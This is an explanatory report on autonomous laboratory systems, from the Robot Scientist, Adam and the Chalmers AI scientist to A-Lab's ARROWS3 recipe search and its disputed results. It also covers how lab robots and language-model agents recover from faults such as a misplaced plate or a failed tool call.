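Yeast makes its amino acids through chains of chemical reactions. Each reaction needs an enzyme, and genes carry the instructions for the enzymes. If biologists delete one of these genes, the chain breaks and the cell may stop growing until it is fed a substance normally made later in the chain. The substances that restore growth therefore indicate which reaction is missing.

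In *The Robot Scientist Project*, King, Young and colleagues (2005) describe writing this biology as a logic program. The program deduces that a mutant will grow if a path of working reactions leads from its nutrients to three particular amino acids, including tryptophan. It forms hypotheses by abduction, which infers a fact that would explain an observation. For example, one of its rules is that a cell that grows can make tryptophan. If a mutant does not grow, the program abduces that it cannot make tryptophan. This inference isn't logically valid, because the mutant might lack something else, so the conclusion needs testing. Each hypothesis links one gene to one reaction.

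An experiment consists of feeding a mutant one or two substances and seeing whether it grows. It divides the remaining hypotheses into those that predict growth and those that do not. The program looks for the experiment with the lowest expected total cost of reaching a single hypothesis. Calculating this exactly would take too long, so it uses an approximation:

$$\mathrm{EC}(H,T)\approx\min_{t\in T}\Big[C_t+\bar{C}\,\big(p(t)\,J_{H[t]}+(1-p(t))\,J_{H[\bar t]}\big)\Big],\qquad J_H=-\sum_{h\in H}p(h)\,\lfloor\log_2 p(h)\rfloor$$

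*H* is the set of remaining hypotheses and *T* is the set of available experiments. *C<sub>t</sub>* is the price of experiment *t*, and *C̄* is the average price of the other experiments. The probability of growth, *p(t)*, is the combined probability of the hypotheses that predict growth. *J* estimates how many more experiments the program will need after each result. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* (Sverchkov and Craven, 2017) explains *J* by analogy with a binary code. A series of yes-or-no results identifies a hypothesis in the same way that a string of bits identifies a message.

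Suppose four hypotheses are equally likely and other experiments cost £20 on average. A £10 experiment that separates one hypothesis from the other three has a one-in-four chance of identifying the correct one. Otherwise it leaves about two more experiments to run, so the expected total cost is £10 + 0.75 × 2 × £20, or £40. A £15 experiment that splits the hypotheses into two pairs always leaves one more experiment to run, for a total of £35, so the program chooses it. A £1 experiment for which all four hypotheses predicted the same result would have an expected total of £41, because it would rule none of them out.

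The 2004 task had eight mutants and nine substances, which gave 360 possible experiments. According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, running them all would have taken more than 180 days, but the team allowed only five rounds, or ten days. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reports that the program's strategy cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. King and colleagues found that the strategy performed as well as the best humans they tested. For five of the eight genes, two to four reactions remained possible at the end because none of the nine substances could distinguish between them.

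### One gene from gap to confirmation

Adam's model covered more than a thousand reactions, compared with about ten in the first model, and purely logical abduction was too inefficient at that size. The *Supporting Online Material* that the team published with Adam's results in 2009 describes the method that replaced it. The software finds a reaction that yeast is thought to perform but for which its model has no gene. It looks up genes from other species that encode the enzyme for that reaction, searches the yeast genome for similar sequences, and hypothesises that each match encodes the same enzyme.

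One of the gaps was an enzyme that yeast uses to make lysine. Biologists had studied the enzyme since the 1950s. Adam's database held only one gene with the matching label, and it came from a rat. The search returned three similar yeast genes, and the closest match, YER152C, had no known function. If YER152C encoded the enzyme, a strain without it should respond differently from normal yeast to substances near that point in the lysine pathway.

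Adam's software listed the substances within two reactions of the gap and found three of them in stock. It laid out plates with 24 repeats of each combination of strain and growth medium. The robots grew the yeast, plate readers tracked its growth, and a statistical classifier tested whether the two strains responded differently. It found a difference, and also found one for strains without either of the other two candidate genes. People then made double mutants and tested the enzymes by hand, and concluded that YER152C probably encodes the enzyme. But the gap was smaller than it had looked, because a public database already linked one of the other two genes to this reaction.

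Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010) report in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* that Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. They found that the literature already contained good evidence for another six.

Adam's hypothesis that the gene BCY1 encodes the enzyme glutaminase was probably wrong, even though all 11 substances predicted to affect the mutant's growth did so. BCY1 was already known to help regulate other enzymes, which might explain the same results. Adam's model contained no regulation of this kind, so the software could not generate that explanation.

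### What the Chalmers system proposed and what held up

King's group built its next machine, Eve, to look for drugs. According to *Genesis* (2024), Eve's most significant discovery was that triclosan, an antimicrobial used in toothpaste, blocks an enzyme in malaria parasites. On 30 September 2026, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced that Eve had gained language models and automated reasoning. The announcement, Wik's *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (2026), describes an AI scientist that identifies promising questions about yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the results.

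*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which hypotheses come from pattern mining and regression, not from the language model. A pattern-mining program searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast and found 735 rules describing groups of mutants. A regression then linked the rules to amino acid levels that other researchers had measured in thousands of mutants, which produced 1,933 hypotheses. One rule, for example, connected poor resistance to lithium with low arginine inside the cell, which suggested that feeding the cells arginine would protect them.

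The next stage used the language model, GPT-4o. In one call, it explained a hypothesis and drafted several experimental plans, and in another it picked the best. After a person had checked that plan for safety, GPT-4o turned it into a machine-readable file in a third call, and software validated the file. Robots prepared the plates and grew the yeast for 20 hours, and a mass spectrometer measured the substances inside the cells. Brunnsåker and colleagues acknowledge that rule-based programs could have replaced the language model in some of these steps.

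They report nine hypotheses:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Arginine makes caffeine more toxic | As predicted |
| Glutamate makes spermine more toxic | As predicted |
| Aminoadipate protects against formic acid | As predicted |
| Glutamate makes formic acid more toxic | Opposite effect |
| Glutamine protects against acetic acid | Opposite effect |
| Lysine makes concentrated sucrose more harmful | Opposite effect |
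| Arginine protects against lithium | No clear effect |
| Proline protects against lactic acid | No clear effect |
| Proline makes formic acid more toxic | No clear effect |

Only three of the nine hypotheses succeeded, two of them partially. The hypotheses assumed that feeding cells a substance would raise its level inside them. Among the successes, this happened only with arginine and caffeine. Some of the failures still revealed strong, unexpected effects, such as lysine protecting yeast against sucrose.

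After glutamate failed to make formic acid more toxic, a regression on the data from that experiment ranked the substances inside the cells by how well they predicted growth. Aminoadipate was the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock, and it became the subject of the next hypothesis. The last hypothesis in the table, about proline, needed no new experiment because proline had served as a control in the aminoadipate test. A database query found those results, which showed no loss of resistance.

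People prepared stock solutions, sometimes carried plates, and moved files between machines that had no network connection. Brunnsåker and colleagues write that the system needs no intellectual input from humans beyond defining its scope and limitations.

### What people had already settled

Defining the scope settled a great deal in both systems.

| | Adam and its 2004 predecessor | The Chalmers system |
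|---|---|---|
| Source of the research question | The team asked which genes encode particular enzymes | The team chose to study how nutrients alter the effects of chemical stress, and software picked the pairs |
| Limits on the hypotheses | One gene linked to one reaction or enzyme, using a supplied model and databases | One change in the cell linked to one effect, using terms and facts from existing databases |
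| Fate of a refuted hypothesis | In the 2004 task, the program removed it and chose the next experiment to separate the rest. Adam kept its results in a database | A database keeps it with its results for later queries, and one refutation led to a new hypothesis |

The AI therefore identifies biological questions, as the announcement claims, only in the sense that it identifies particular pairs, such as arginine and caffeine. It does not identify the kind of question. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) gives a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. Adam fits level 3, where a system runs the whole loop within a question and a set of actions that people have defined. The Chalmers system falls partly into level 2, where people must still approve steps or transfer information between them. It therefore needs more human help than Adam in this respect, even though it is newer and has a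 language model.

The background section's first question was whether a component would act differently if its actions had different effects. The 2004 program would, provided its hypotheses covered the difference. With a mutant lacking a different gene, it would get different results and choose different later experiments. But if someone replaced the tryptophan with an inert powder, the program would still treat each failure to grow as evidence about the gene, because its model of what tryptophan does is fixed. An optimiser would adapt to the powder, because it learns what each ingredient does from the results.

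Adam's search for unknown genes responded less to new results, because the software tested whichever nearby substances were in stock. The Chalmers system ranked its hypotheses using old data, so a failed prediction did not change the ranking of the others. The aminoadipate follow-up and the proline query did depend on new results.

People could easily have listed the possible responses in advance for the 360 experiments of 2004. Nobody wrote out the later hypotheses one by one, but people fixed their form and software filled in the names. GPT-4o had more freedom in drafting plans, within the laboratory's constraints. Other researchers have directly tested a separate question, whether such models redesign an experiment when the results call for it.

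Both systems could also restart from their records. The Chalmers database stores every GPT-4o query and reply. A new call to GPT-4o might produce a different plan, but the system requests several versions anyway.

### Search or a modest form of agency

One reading is that hypothesis formation here is just search over a model that people supplied. Much of the argument for this comes from King, who observes that a scientist can discover only what its language can represent. Once the team had fixed Adam's model, databases and search procedure, the three candidate genes for the lysine enzyme followed automatically. The function of YER152C was new to biologists, but a search can find something that nobody knew. The Chalmers program could produce all 1,933 hypotheses before any robot moved, so it did not choose them for their effect on anything. That step is therefore not goal-directed under Kenton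 and colleagues' causal test.

The other reading is that revising a model in light of evidence already involves a little agency. King defines an AI scientist as an agent, using a textbook definition of an agent as something that perceives its environment and acts to maximise its chance of achieving its goals. The 2004 program fits this well, since each result changed which explanations were still open, and therefore which experiment came next. It also selected experiments on a different basis from an optimiser, which may run a recipe mainly because it will probably work. A mutant growing well was useful to the Robot Scientist only as evidence about which hypothesis was true.

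Brunnsåker and colleagues use "agency" differently, to mean the tools and techniques available to a scientist. By that definition, the Chalmers system gained agency when it acquired a mass spectrometer, but gaining agency in this sense doesn't show whether the system has a goal.

The second reading seems right about choosing experiments, but revision alone is weak evidence of agency. A spam filter revises its model whenever someone marks a message as junk, but it does nothing to obtain more informative messages. The 2004 program did act to get better evidence, so it was goal-directed as an optimiser is, only until its task ended. In lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the program's main loop runs only while more than one hypothesis remains. When the loop ends, someone has to give the program another gene.

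The BCY1 error shows that revising hypotheses is also different from revising the model's vocabulary. The results fitted Adam's hypothesis, so the software had no grounds for rejecting it. People found the problem by reading the literature, and fixing it would mean adding a kind of regulation that the model could not represent. King says that more autonomous AI scientists will need, among other things, the ability to change how they represent a problem.

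## How do laboratories change the plan after a failed synthesis?

When one of Adam's hypotheses failed, the software could move on to the next, but a laboratory trying to make a particular material has to find another way of making it. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, does this for inorganic powders, which it makes by mixing and heating other powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes 17 days in which A-Lab tried 353 recipes for 57 target compounds, and about 70 per cent of the recipes failed.

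### A-Lab's loop

The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of computed material properties. The team looked for compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly stable and that were missing from the main database of experimentally determined crystal structures. It excluded compounds containing radioactive, toxic or very rare elements, and any with a recipe in a collection extracted from more than 24,000 publications. From the 146 candidates that were also expected to be stable in air, people picked 57 whose ingredients were easy to obtain.

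For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients, or precursors. The first set used the most common precursor for each element. For the others, the model found known materials similar to the target and adapted their recipes. For example, to make a magnesium nickel phosphate, it took the recipe for a barium magnesium phosphate and replaced barium carbonate with nickel oxide. A second model predicted a temperature for each recipe, and A-Lab used the average so that all the recipes for a target could share a furnace. So none of these first recipes was a response to the failure of another.

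A-Lab's robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and put it in an X-ray diffractometer. Each crystalline compound, or phase, scatters X-rays at characteristic angles, so the peaks in the pattern indicate which phases are present. A neural network proposed a list of phases. A second program then worked out the proportion of each phase by weight using Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the mixture until its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. The target's proportion was the yield. If the yield was above 50 per cent, A-Lab stopped working on that target. If none of the first recipes achieved this, an algorithm called ARROWS3 took over.

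### How ARROWS3 searches for another recipe

ARROWS3 ranks recipes by their thermodynamic driving force, the free energy that a reaction would release. As Szymanski, Nevatia and colleagues (2023) explain in *Autonomous decision making for solid-state synthesis of inorganic materials*, reactions with a large driving force tend to go fastest. But mixed powders often form other compounds, called intermediates, before they form the target. If an intermediate is very stable, little energy remains for the last step. The algorithm therefore uses two quantities:

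$$\Delta G=G_{\text{products}}-G_{\text{precursors}},\qquad \Delta G'=G_{\text{products}}-G_{\text{intermediates}}$$

*G* is free energy, and the products are the target and any gases given off. A more negative Δ*G* means a larger driving force. In one test, which targeted a lithium titanium phosphate, Δ*G* from the precursors was −58 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom. But by 400 °C the powders had formed intermediates, and Δ*G*′ from those was only −6 meV per atom.

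The search has five steps.

1. List every combination of the available precursors that could give the target's composition, and rank the combinations by Δ*G*.
2. Heat the highest-ranked combinations at several temperatures, starting low, and identify the phases present at each.
3. Work out which two phases reacted to form each new one, and record the pair, the product and the temperature. Also record pairs that did not react.
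4. Use this record to predict the intermediates in untested combinations, and calculate Δ*G*′ for each.
5. Rank the combinations again by Δ*G*′ and test the best ones. Repeat until the yield is high enough or nothing is left to test.

The third step relies on solid powders reacting where their grains touch, usually only two phases at a time. This assumption can fail if something melts.

After a failed synthesis, A-Lab first retested the same precursors at 300 °C below the original temperature, then raised the temperature in steps of 100 °C, to identify the intermediates that had formed on the way. If a new combination gave the same intermediates as one that had already failed, the algorithm did not heat it any further, because the rest of the reaction should be the same. This rule could remove up to 80 per cent of the possible experiments.

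Szymanski, Nevatia and colleagues tested ARROWS3 on YBCO, a superconductor made of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen. They first tried 47 combinations of precursors at four temperatures each, and only ten of the 188 experiments produced pure YBCO. ARROWS3 found all ten after 87 experiments, while Bayesian optimisation needed 164 on average. At one point, ARROWS3 had recorded that barium oxide and copper oxide form a compound that then reacts with yttrium oxide to give an inert by-product. It moved combinations containing those pairs down the ranking and soon found three more successful recipes. The comparison favours ARROWS3, though, because the Bayesian optimiser received only an arbitrary label for each precursor and no information about its chemistry.

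### From a glassy failure to a 75 per cent yield

The supplement to the A-Lab paper describes the whole search for one target, the calcium iron phosphate CaFe<sub>2</sub>P<sub>2</sub>O<sub>9</sub>. The literature-based model proposed four sets of precursors. At 1,100 °C, all four gave glassy samples with little of the target, probably because they had melted. ARROWS3 tested them again at 800 °C and later added two more sets.

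| Set | Calcium source | Iron source | Phosphate source | Result at 800 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Carbonate | Fe<sub>2</sub>O<sub>3</sub> | Diammonium phosphate | Calcium phosphate and iron phosphate |
| B | Oxide | Fe<sub>2</sub>O<sub>3</sub> | Diammonium phosphate | The same |
| C | Hydroxide | Fe<sub>2</sub>O<sub>3</sub> | Diammonium phosphate | The same |
| D | Oxide | Fe<sub>3</sub>O<sub>4</sub> | Monoammonium phosphate | The same |
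| E | Oxide | Fe<sub>2</sub>O<sub>3</sub> | Monoammonium phosphate | Similar to A–D |
| F | Oxide | Fe<sub>3</sub>O<sub>4</sub> | Diammonium phosphate | Peaks that matched no known phase |

Sets A to D all formed calcium phosphate and iron phosphate, and the driving force from those two compounds to the target was only 8 meV per atom. The algorithm recorded five pairwise reactions, including one between Fe<sub>2</sub>O<sub>3</sub> and diammonium phosphate and one between Fe<sub>3</sub>O<sub>4</sub> and monoammonium phosphate, each of which gave iron phosphate.

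Sets E and F swapped these partners. Every ingredient had already appeared in an earlier set, but nobody had tested the two new pairings of iron oxide and phosphate. The record contained no reaction for either pairing, so ARROWS3 did not predict that iron phosphate would form. It therefore ranked both sets highly, even though it had no positive evidence that they would work.

Set E behaved like the earlier sets, but set F reacted differently, so the algorithm treated it as a second reaction path and heated one set from each path to 900 °C. Set E hardly changed, but set F produced a new intermediate, CaFe<sub>3</sub>P<sub>3</sub>O<sub>13</sub>. The driving force for this intermediate to react with calcium oxide and form the target was 77 meV per atom. At 1,000 °C, set F gave a yield of 75 per cent, above the 50 per cent threshold, so the search ended.

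The search for a calcium titanium nickel phosphate, CaTiNiP<sub>2</sub>O<sub>9</sub>, ended when A-Lab had no other reaction paths to test. The available precursors gave 18 combinations, each of which A-Lab could heat to four temperatures, for 72 possible experiments. Earlier A-Lab experiments had shown that calcium hydroxide turns into calcium oxide below 700 °C, so the algorithm skipped every combination that contained the hydroxide, which left 48 experiments. All of these led to one of two sets of intermediates, and neither set reacted further in the four hours allowed.

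### How often replanning helped

The A-Lab team first published its results in 2023 as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. It revised the figures in an *Author Correction* in January 2026, after other chemists had questioned the novelty of the compounds and the X-ray analysis.

| | As first published | As corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made with a first recipe | 35 | 30 |
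| Made only with a recipe from the search | 6 | 6 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 4 |
| Not made | 17 | 17 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |

In both versions, most successes needed no replanning. In the corrected figures, 23 targets clearly failed with their first recipes, and the search found working recipes for six of them (about a quarter). It also raised the yields of three other targets that the first recipes had made to some extent.

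Slow reactions accounted for 11 of the 17 failures. In each of these, at least one step had a driving force below 50 meV per atom. One target failed because a phosphate precursor evaporated, and another because the sample melted and cooled into a glass. A third target was less stable than competing compounds, so the team had expected it to fail. For the remaining three, Szymanski and colleagues suspect that the database was wrong about the targets' stability.

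Chemists have standard remedies for slow reactions, such as more heat, more time, or grinding the product and heating it again. ARROWS3 could not select any of these, so people retried six of the 11 targets at higher temperatures and reground and reheated the other five. One target from each group succeeded. Counting these two would raise the success rate to 67 per cent.

ARROWS3 also could not correct errors in the database that supplied all its energies. Every attempt to make La<sub>5</sub>Mn<sub>5</sub>O<sub>16</sub> produced LaMnO<sub>3</sub> instead. According to the database, LaMnO<sub>3</sub> is highly unstable, but chemists have often made it. ARROWS3 could record that LaMnO<sub>3</sub> had formed, but could not revise its energy. People noticed the contradiction and concluded that the calculation was probably at fault.

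### Was the success score right?

Soon after the paper appeared, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised doubts about the X-ray analysis. He then worked with Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton on a detailed critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu et al., 2024). They examined the 41 original successes and the two compounds that people had made by hand, found significant problems with 42 of the 43, and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

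The most common problem involved disorder. One target was an oxide of lead, tin and antimony. The calculations put the tin and antimony atoms in separate, regular positions, but in the 1980s chemists had reported a compound of the same composition with the two elements distributed at random over those positions. The two versions have almost identical diffraction patterns, so a good match to the first does not rule out the second. Leeman and colleagues could fit A-Lab's data with the known compound and some tin oxide.

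They looked most closely at 36 compounds that the team had classed as full successes. For 24, they found no evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted, and a disordered version was already known. In 18 cases, the fitted model was very poor and often missed strong peaks. In eight, the team had fitted a different structure from the one predicted, usually a disordered version. Three compounds were already in the literature in the predicted form. Some compounds had several of these problems.

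CaFe<sub>2</sub>P<sub>2</sub>O<sub>9</sub> was the only compound without any. Leeman and colleagues thought A-Lab had convincingly made it, although other researchers had described the same compound as a natural mineral in 2023. The search that led to set F therefore probably reached its target.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with further data. He accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve (Chemistry World, 2024). In the later correction, Szymanski and colleagues explain that by "novel" they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also reanalysed the patterns by hand, checking whether any known phase other than the target could explain the peaks. The reanalysis confirmed 36 of 40 successes and left four inconclusive. They removed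 one further compound because its recipe had been in the training data by mistake.

The correction largely settles the question of novelty in the critics' favour. It also answers one of their main objections to the method, that nobody had properly tested the alternatives. But the corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, whereas Leeman and colleagues insist that ordered and disordered versions are different materials, with different magnetic and electrical properties. The 36 successes are therefore reasonable evidence that A-Lab can make a compound of roughly the requested kind, but much weaker evidence that it made the exact structures in the database.

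This dispute matters for replanning because A-Lab changed its plan only when the measured yield was low. If the software mistook a known compound for the target, it recorded a high yield and stopped, whereas failing to detect a target that was present would have led to more experiments.

The refinement program could not have caught such a mistake, because its objective was to match the calculated pattern to the measured one. Leeman and colleagues argue that no measure of fit is enough to show that a model is right. An expert would also ask whether known compounds fit equally well, and whether a single missing peak rules out the proposed structure. In A-Lab, people asked these questions after the experiments were over, so the answers did not affect what the laboratory did.

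Engineers could build some of these checks into the loop. In a conference abstract, Recatala Gomez (2026) describes a version of A-Lab that adds energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy, which measures the elements in a sample. This could reveal that a phosphate had evaporated, but it could not distinguish an ordered compound from a disordered one with the same composition. Even with a better check, the loop would still work towards a score that people had chosen, and in this case people outside the project were the first to see that the score was unreliable.

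### The level of replanning that A-Lab reached

A-Lab replanned at the lowest of the three levels, the settings. It chose new precursors and temperatures from lists that people had supplied. A new precursor can completely change the chemistry, but the robots weighed, mixed, heated and measured in the same order whichever powders they used. The tests at lower temperatures come closest to a change of workflow because they were meant to diagnose a failure, but they were also a fixed part of the procedure, and ARROWS3 could not add new kinds of test.

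ARROWS3 could not even adjust every setting. In an earlier trial on a sodium tellurium molybdenum oxide, the best recipe gave a yield of 62 per cent after the standard four hours of heating. Szymanski and colleagues suspected that the reaction needed more time, so they doubled the heating time, and the yield rose to 94 per cent. The algorithm could not have made this change because heating time was not one of its variables.

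People also replanned at the two higher levels. They changed the workflow by regrinding and reheating the failed samples. They reconsidered the research question when they decided that some targets might not be stable after all, and when they revised what counted as making a target.

ARROWS3 is goal-directed within its fixed search, in the same limited sense as an optimiser. If set F had produced iron phosphate like the others, the algorithm would have recorded the reaction and lowered the ranking of any recipe expected to repeat it. It could choose only from a list of precursors and temperatures. It is also deterministic, so a fresh copy with the same record would choose the same next experiment. The record carried over from one target to the next and held 88 pairwise reactions by the end, but the goal did not carry over, because each search ended when the yield passed 50 per cent or the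 untested paths ran out. After the last path to CaTiNiP<sub>2</sub>O<sub>9</sub> failed, the software had no paths left to test, whereas a chemist who still wanted the compound could have reground the powder or ordered a more reactive precursor.

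## What handles jammed robots, spills and other faults during a run?

A-Lab's recipe search can learn from a failed synthesis only if the robots have carried it out. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that in 2026 a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty precursor container stopped the run, and the robots could not always reset themselves. A graduate student, probably asleep, then got an e-mail and a Slack message, and could log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. A-Lab chose its own recipes but depended on people to fix faults that someone in the room might have cleared by hand in a minute.

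### Seven responses to a missing plate

A laboratory can try several other responses before it calls someone. Suppose that at 9 p.m. a robot arm fails to lift a plate of enzyme samples out of a centrifuge, but the software records that the plate was moved to a refrigerated slot. At 2 a.m. the arm reaches into the slot to take the plate to a plate reader, but the slot is empty.

| Response | How it works | With the missing plate |
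|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Before the run, software compares each instruction with the equipment's known limits and contents | Approves the instruction, because the slot exists and the plan puts a plate in it |
| Retry | Software repeats the same command, usually up to a fixed number of times | Helps if the grip slipped, but here the gripper closes on air again |
| Timeout | Software treats a step as failed if no completion signal arrives in time | Matters if the gripper cannot sense the plate: the reader waits ten minutes for it, and then the software declares a fault |
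| State machine with fault branches | Software is always in one of a fixed set of states and follows written rules from each state to the next | Enters the state "plate missing", scans the barcodes in neighbouring slots, finds nothing and halts |
| Visual inspection | Software compares a camera image with what should be there | Confirms that the slot is empty and, if a camera covers the centrifuge, shows a plate inside it |
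| Diagnosis by a model | A language model reads the log and the images, infers a cause and proposes a repair | Connects the plate in the centrifuge with the 9 p.m. move and proposes fetching it and checking its barcode |
| Halt and call | Software stops the equipment and alerts a person | A student looks at the cameras and decides what to do |

These responses range roughly from simple and narrow to slow and flexible. Timeouts and visual inspection only detect a fault, so something else has to repair it. Retrying is the simplest repair and is usually harmless for a grip, but repeating a dispensing command because the confirmation got lost may add the reagent twice.

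Fault branches work only for faults that someone foresaw. If a programmer had thought to add the centrifuge to the list of places to search, the state machine would have found the plate without a language model. A language model is useful when nobody has written the right branch, but its diagnosis may be wrong, so other software or a person needs to check the repair.

### What a checkpoint cannot restore

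Agents that work only with files can often undo their mistakes. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a checkpoint each time a language-model agent makes a decision. Each checkpoint contains the text the model was working from and the files in its workspace. If the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint, and the system restores the text and files and adds a summary of the failed attempt. The system cannot undo effects outside the workspace, such as requests already sent over a network.

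In a laboratory, the plates, liquids and robot arms are all outside the workspace. Restoring the files from before a spill would make matters worse, because the log would again show a full vial. Samples also keep changing while the software is paused, so when the program resumes where it stopped, the enzyme plate in the centrifuge has been warming since 9 p.m.

The software also has only partial information about what has happened. Zhu and Cai list uncertain sensing, inaccurate movement and wear among the difficulties that physical systems add, and note that researchers have often tested recovery only in settings they could reset. In an example from *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, a robot has to load a balance to 200 grams. The balance reads 150, so the robot picks up a 50-gram weight. If the weight misses the pan, the load is still 150 grams, and a robot that relies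 on its own record of the move will stop too early.

In early tests on this task, a GPT-based controller chose the right weight in all ten trials but completed only eight, partly because it dropped weights. Robots controlled by models that turn camera images directly into movements sometimes transferred the wrong weight successfully. Recovering from a fault on a lab bench therefore requires both the right choice of action and a robot that can carry it out.

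### BioProAgent: correcting the code before anything moves

Some faults begin as bad instructions, which software can catch before any instrument executes them. *BioProAgent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with a deterministic state machine whose states are stages of writing and checking a biology protocol. The model drafts the protocol and converts it into machine code. A rule engine then checks every operation against a registry of limits for 22 instruments. If it finds a dangerous operation, the state machine blocks execution and returns the code to the model with the error message. This rule takes priority over all the others, so the model cannot skip the repair.

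Liu and colleagues planted 30 errors in machine code, ten of each of three kinds: unsafe settings, references to plates or reagents that did not exist, and steps in an impossible order, such as adding a reagent to a sealed plate. BioProAgent corrected 27 of them. Three general-purpose agent designs with the same tools and the same underlying model corrected none. One of these, ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions, retried endlessly in 40 per cent of cases. When the team forbade it to finish until the code passed a check, this happened in every case.

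The state machine was less necessary than the score of zero suggests. DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, corrected 28 of the 30 errors when the team gave it only the task. Gemini-3-Pro-Think, another such model, corrected 22. Liu and colleagues say that their design lets a smaller model do the work faster, in an average of 128 seconds against DeepSeek's 196, and that DeepSeek on its own set parameters much less accurately in long protocols.

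The BioProAgent test took place entirely in simulation, so it involved no real jams or spills. BioProAgent is a sophisticated input validator, and it would probably have approved the command to fetch the missing plate because the command itself contained no mistake.

### k-agents: a model that decides whether to repeat a step

Other faults appear only in the results. *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes k-agents, a system from Oxford and Toronto that calibrates qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Calibration means finding the microwave pulses that control each qubit, and the right settings drift over time.

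A language model first splits a written procedure into stages, each with one instruction and a rule, in ordinary English, for choosing the next stage. After each experiment, inspection agents, which are further calls to models that can read images, examine the plots and report whether the experiment worked. People supply the criteria and some example plots, which made the inspections considerably more accurate. The stages form a state machine, and the controlling model chooses each transition by reading the report and the rule.

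In one calibration, the first measurement contained too few oscillations to estimate the qubit's frequency, so the system repeated it over a longer time. A plain retry would have produced another measurement that was too short. After several failures at one step, the system returned to the previous stage.

In a harder test, Cao and colleagues had the system look for pulses that would link two qubits. It ran for three hours, with a limit of 100 experiments and 20 frequencies, and found a working combination. The calls to the language model cost less than five dollars.

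Cao and colleagues point out that a failed attempt on their quantum processor does little damage, so the system can try again. A bad pulse uses up no sample and leaves the qubit intact for the next experiment. They note that this may not hold in other laboratories. The system could not pause mid-procedure to let someone intervene. In an emergency, people could only terminate the whole program.

### The Automata demonstration

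The most direct example of a model recovering from a physical fault comes from the companies that sell the technology. On 27 August 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a preview of a specification for connecting AI agents to equipment, which Forlini (2026) describes as the company's first venture into physical AI. According to the *Model Hardware Standard research preview*, laboratories typically need weeks or months to connect their instruments because most devices do not communicate with each other. Under the standard, each instrument gets a driver with commands for reading and changing its state, and a reference file lists its safety limits.

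A day later, Automata (2026), which makes laboratory automation systems, described a recovery that used the standard. A robot arm went to collect a tube rack, but the rack wasn't there. Automata's orchestrator, LINQ, registered the error and called Claude, Anthropic's language model. Camera images showed that the rack was still in the centrifuge. Claude proposed picking up the rack, placing it on the scanner and retrying the scan. LINQ checked the proposal, replanned the run and carried out the repair, then used the camera to confirm that the problem was gone before continuing.

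Ordinary software detected the fault, Claude diagnosed it, and the orchestrator kept control of the equipment. Claude had a goal only during a single repair and did not need information about the rest of the run.

Automata reports that misplaced labware causes about 80 per cent of the errors involving its robot arm, so even this narrow ability could prevent many night-time calls. But a rack can be in only a limited number of places on a bench, so a scripted search with cameras or barcodes might find many of the same racks. Automata also says a person still has to deal with some faults, such as a wrongly arranged liquid-handling deck or a room too hot for an incubator to hold its temperature. In these cases, the model can only identify the cause.

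The announcement describes a single scenario and gives neither the number of trials nor a failure rate. Zhu and Cai class the hardware standard as first-party evidence, which can show that a system exists and how it is meant to work, but not how reliable it is. The model had a different job in most early uses of the standard. According to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, an online analysis, the agent in all four published pilots wrote a deterministic script that then ran without the agent.

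### Recovery tests in software

Recovery rates over many trials are available only for software agents. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Babu and Agrawal (2026) built 100 simulated office-style tasks, such as looking up an order or calculating a shipping cost. They made the tools fail at random and compared three ways of recovering. The first repeated the failed call, the second discarded the attempt and planned again from the start, and the third classified the fault and applied a repair meant for that class. For example, the third method waited and retried after a timeout, rewrote incorrectly formatted requests, and fetched fresh data to replace outdated data.

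| Method | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted repair | 94.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Full replanning | 88.2% | 94.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Retry only | 85.3% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

The figures are the shares of tasks completed. Targeted repair is clearly better with one attempt, but with five attempts the difference almost disappears. The repairs came from a fixed table that Babu and Agrawal wrote, so the most successful method was a scripted pipeline. In a smaller test with a real language model choosing the tools, all three methods completed every task, so the results don't show which is best.

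Babu and Agrawal also tested silent failures, in which a tool returns a plausible but wrong answer and no error message. Without a separate check on the answers, 13 to 18 per cent of results were wrong and unnoticed. With the check, none were, although the test included only certain kinds of wrong answer.

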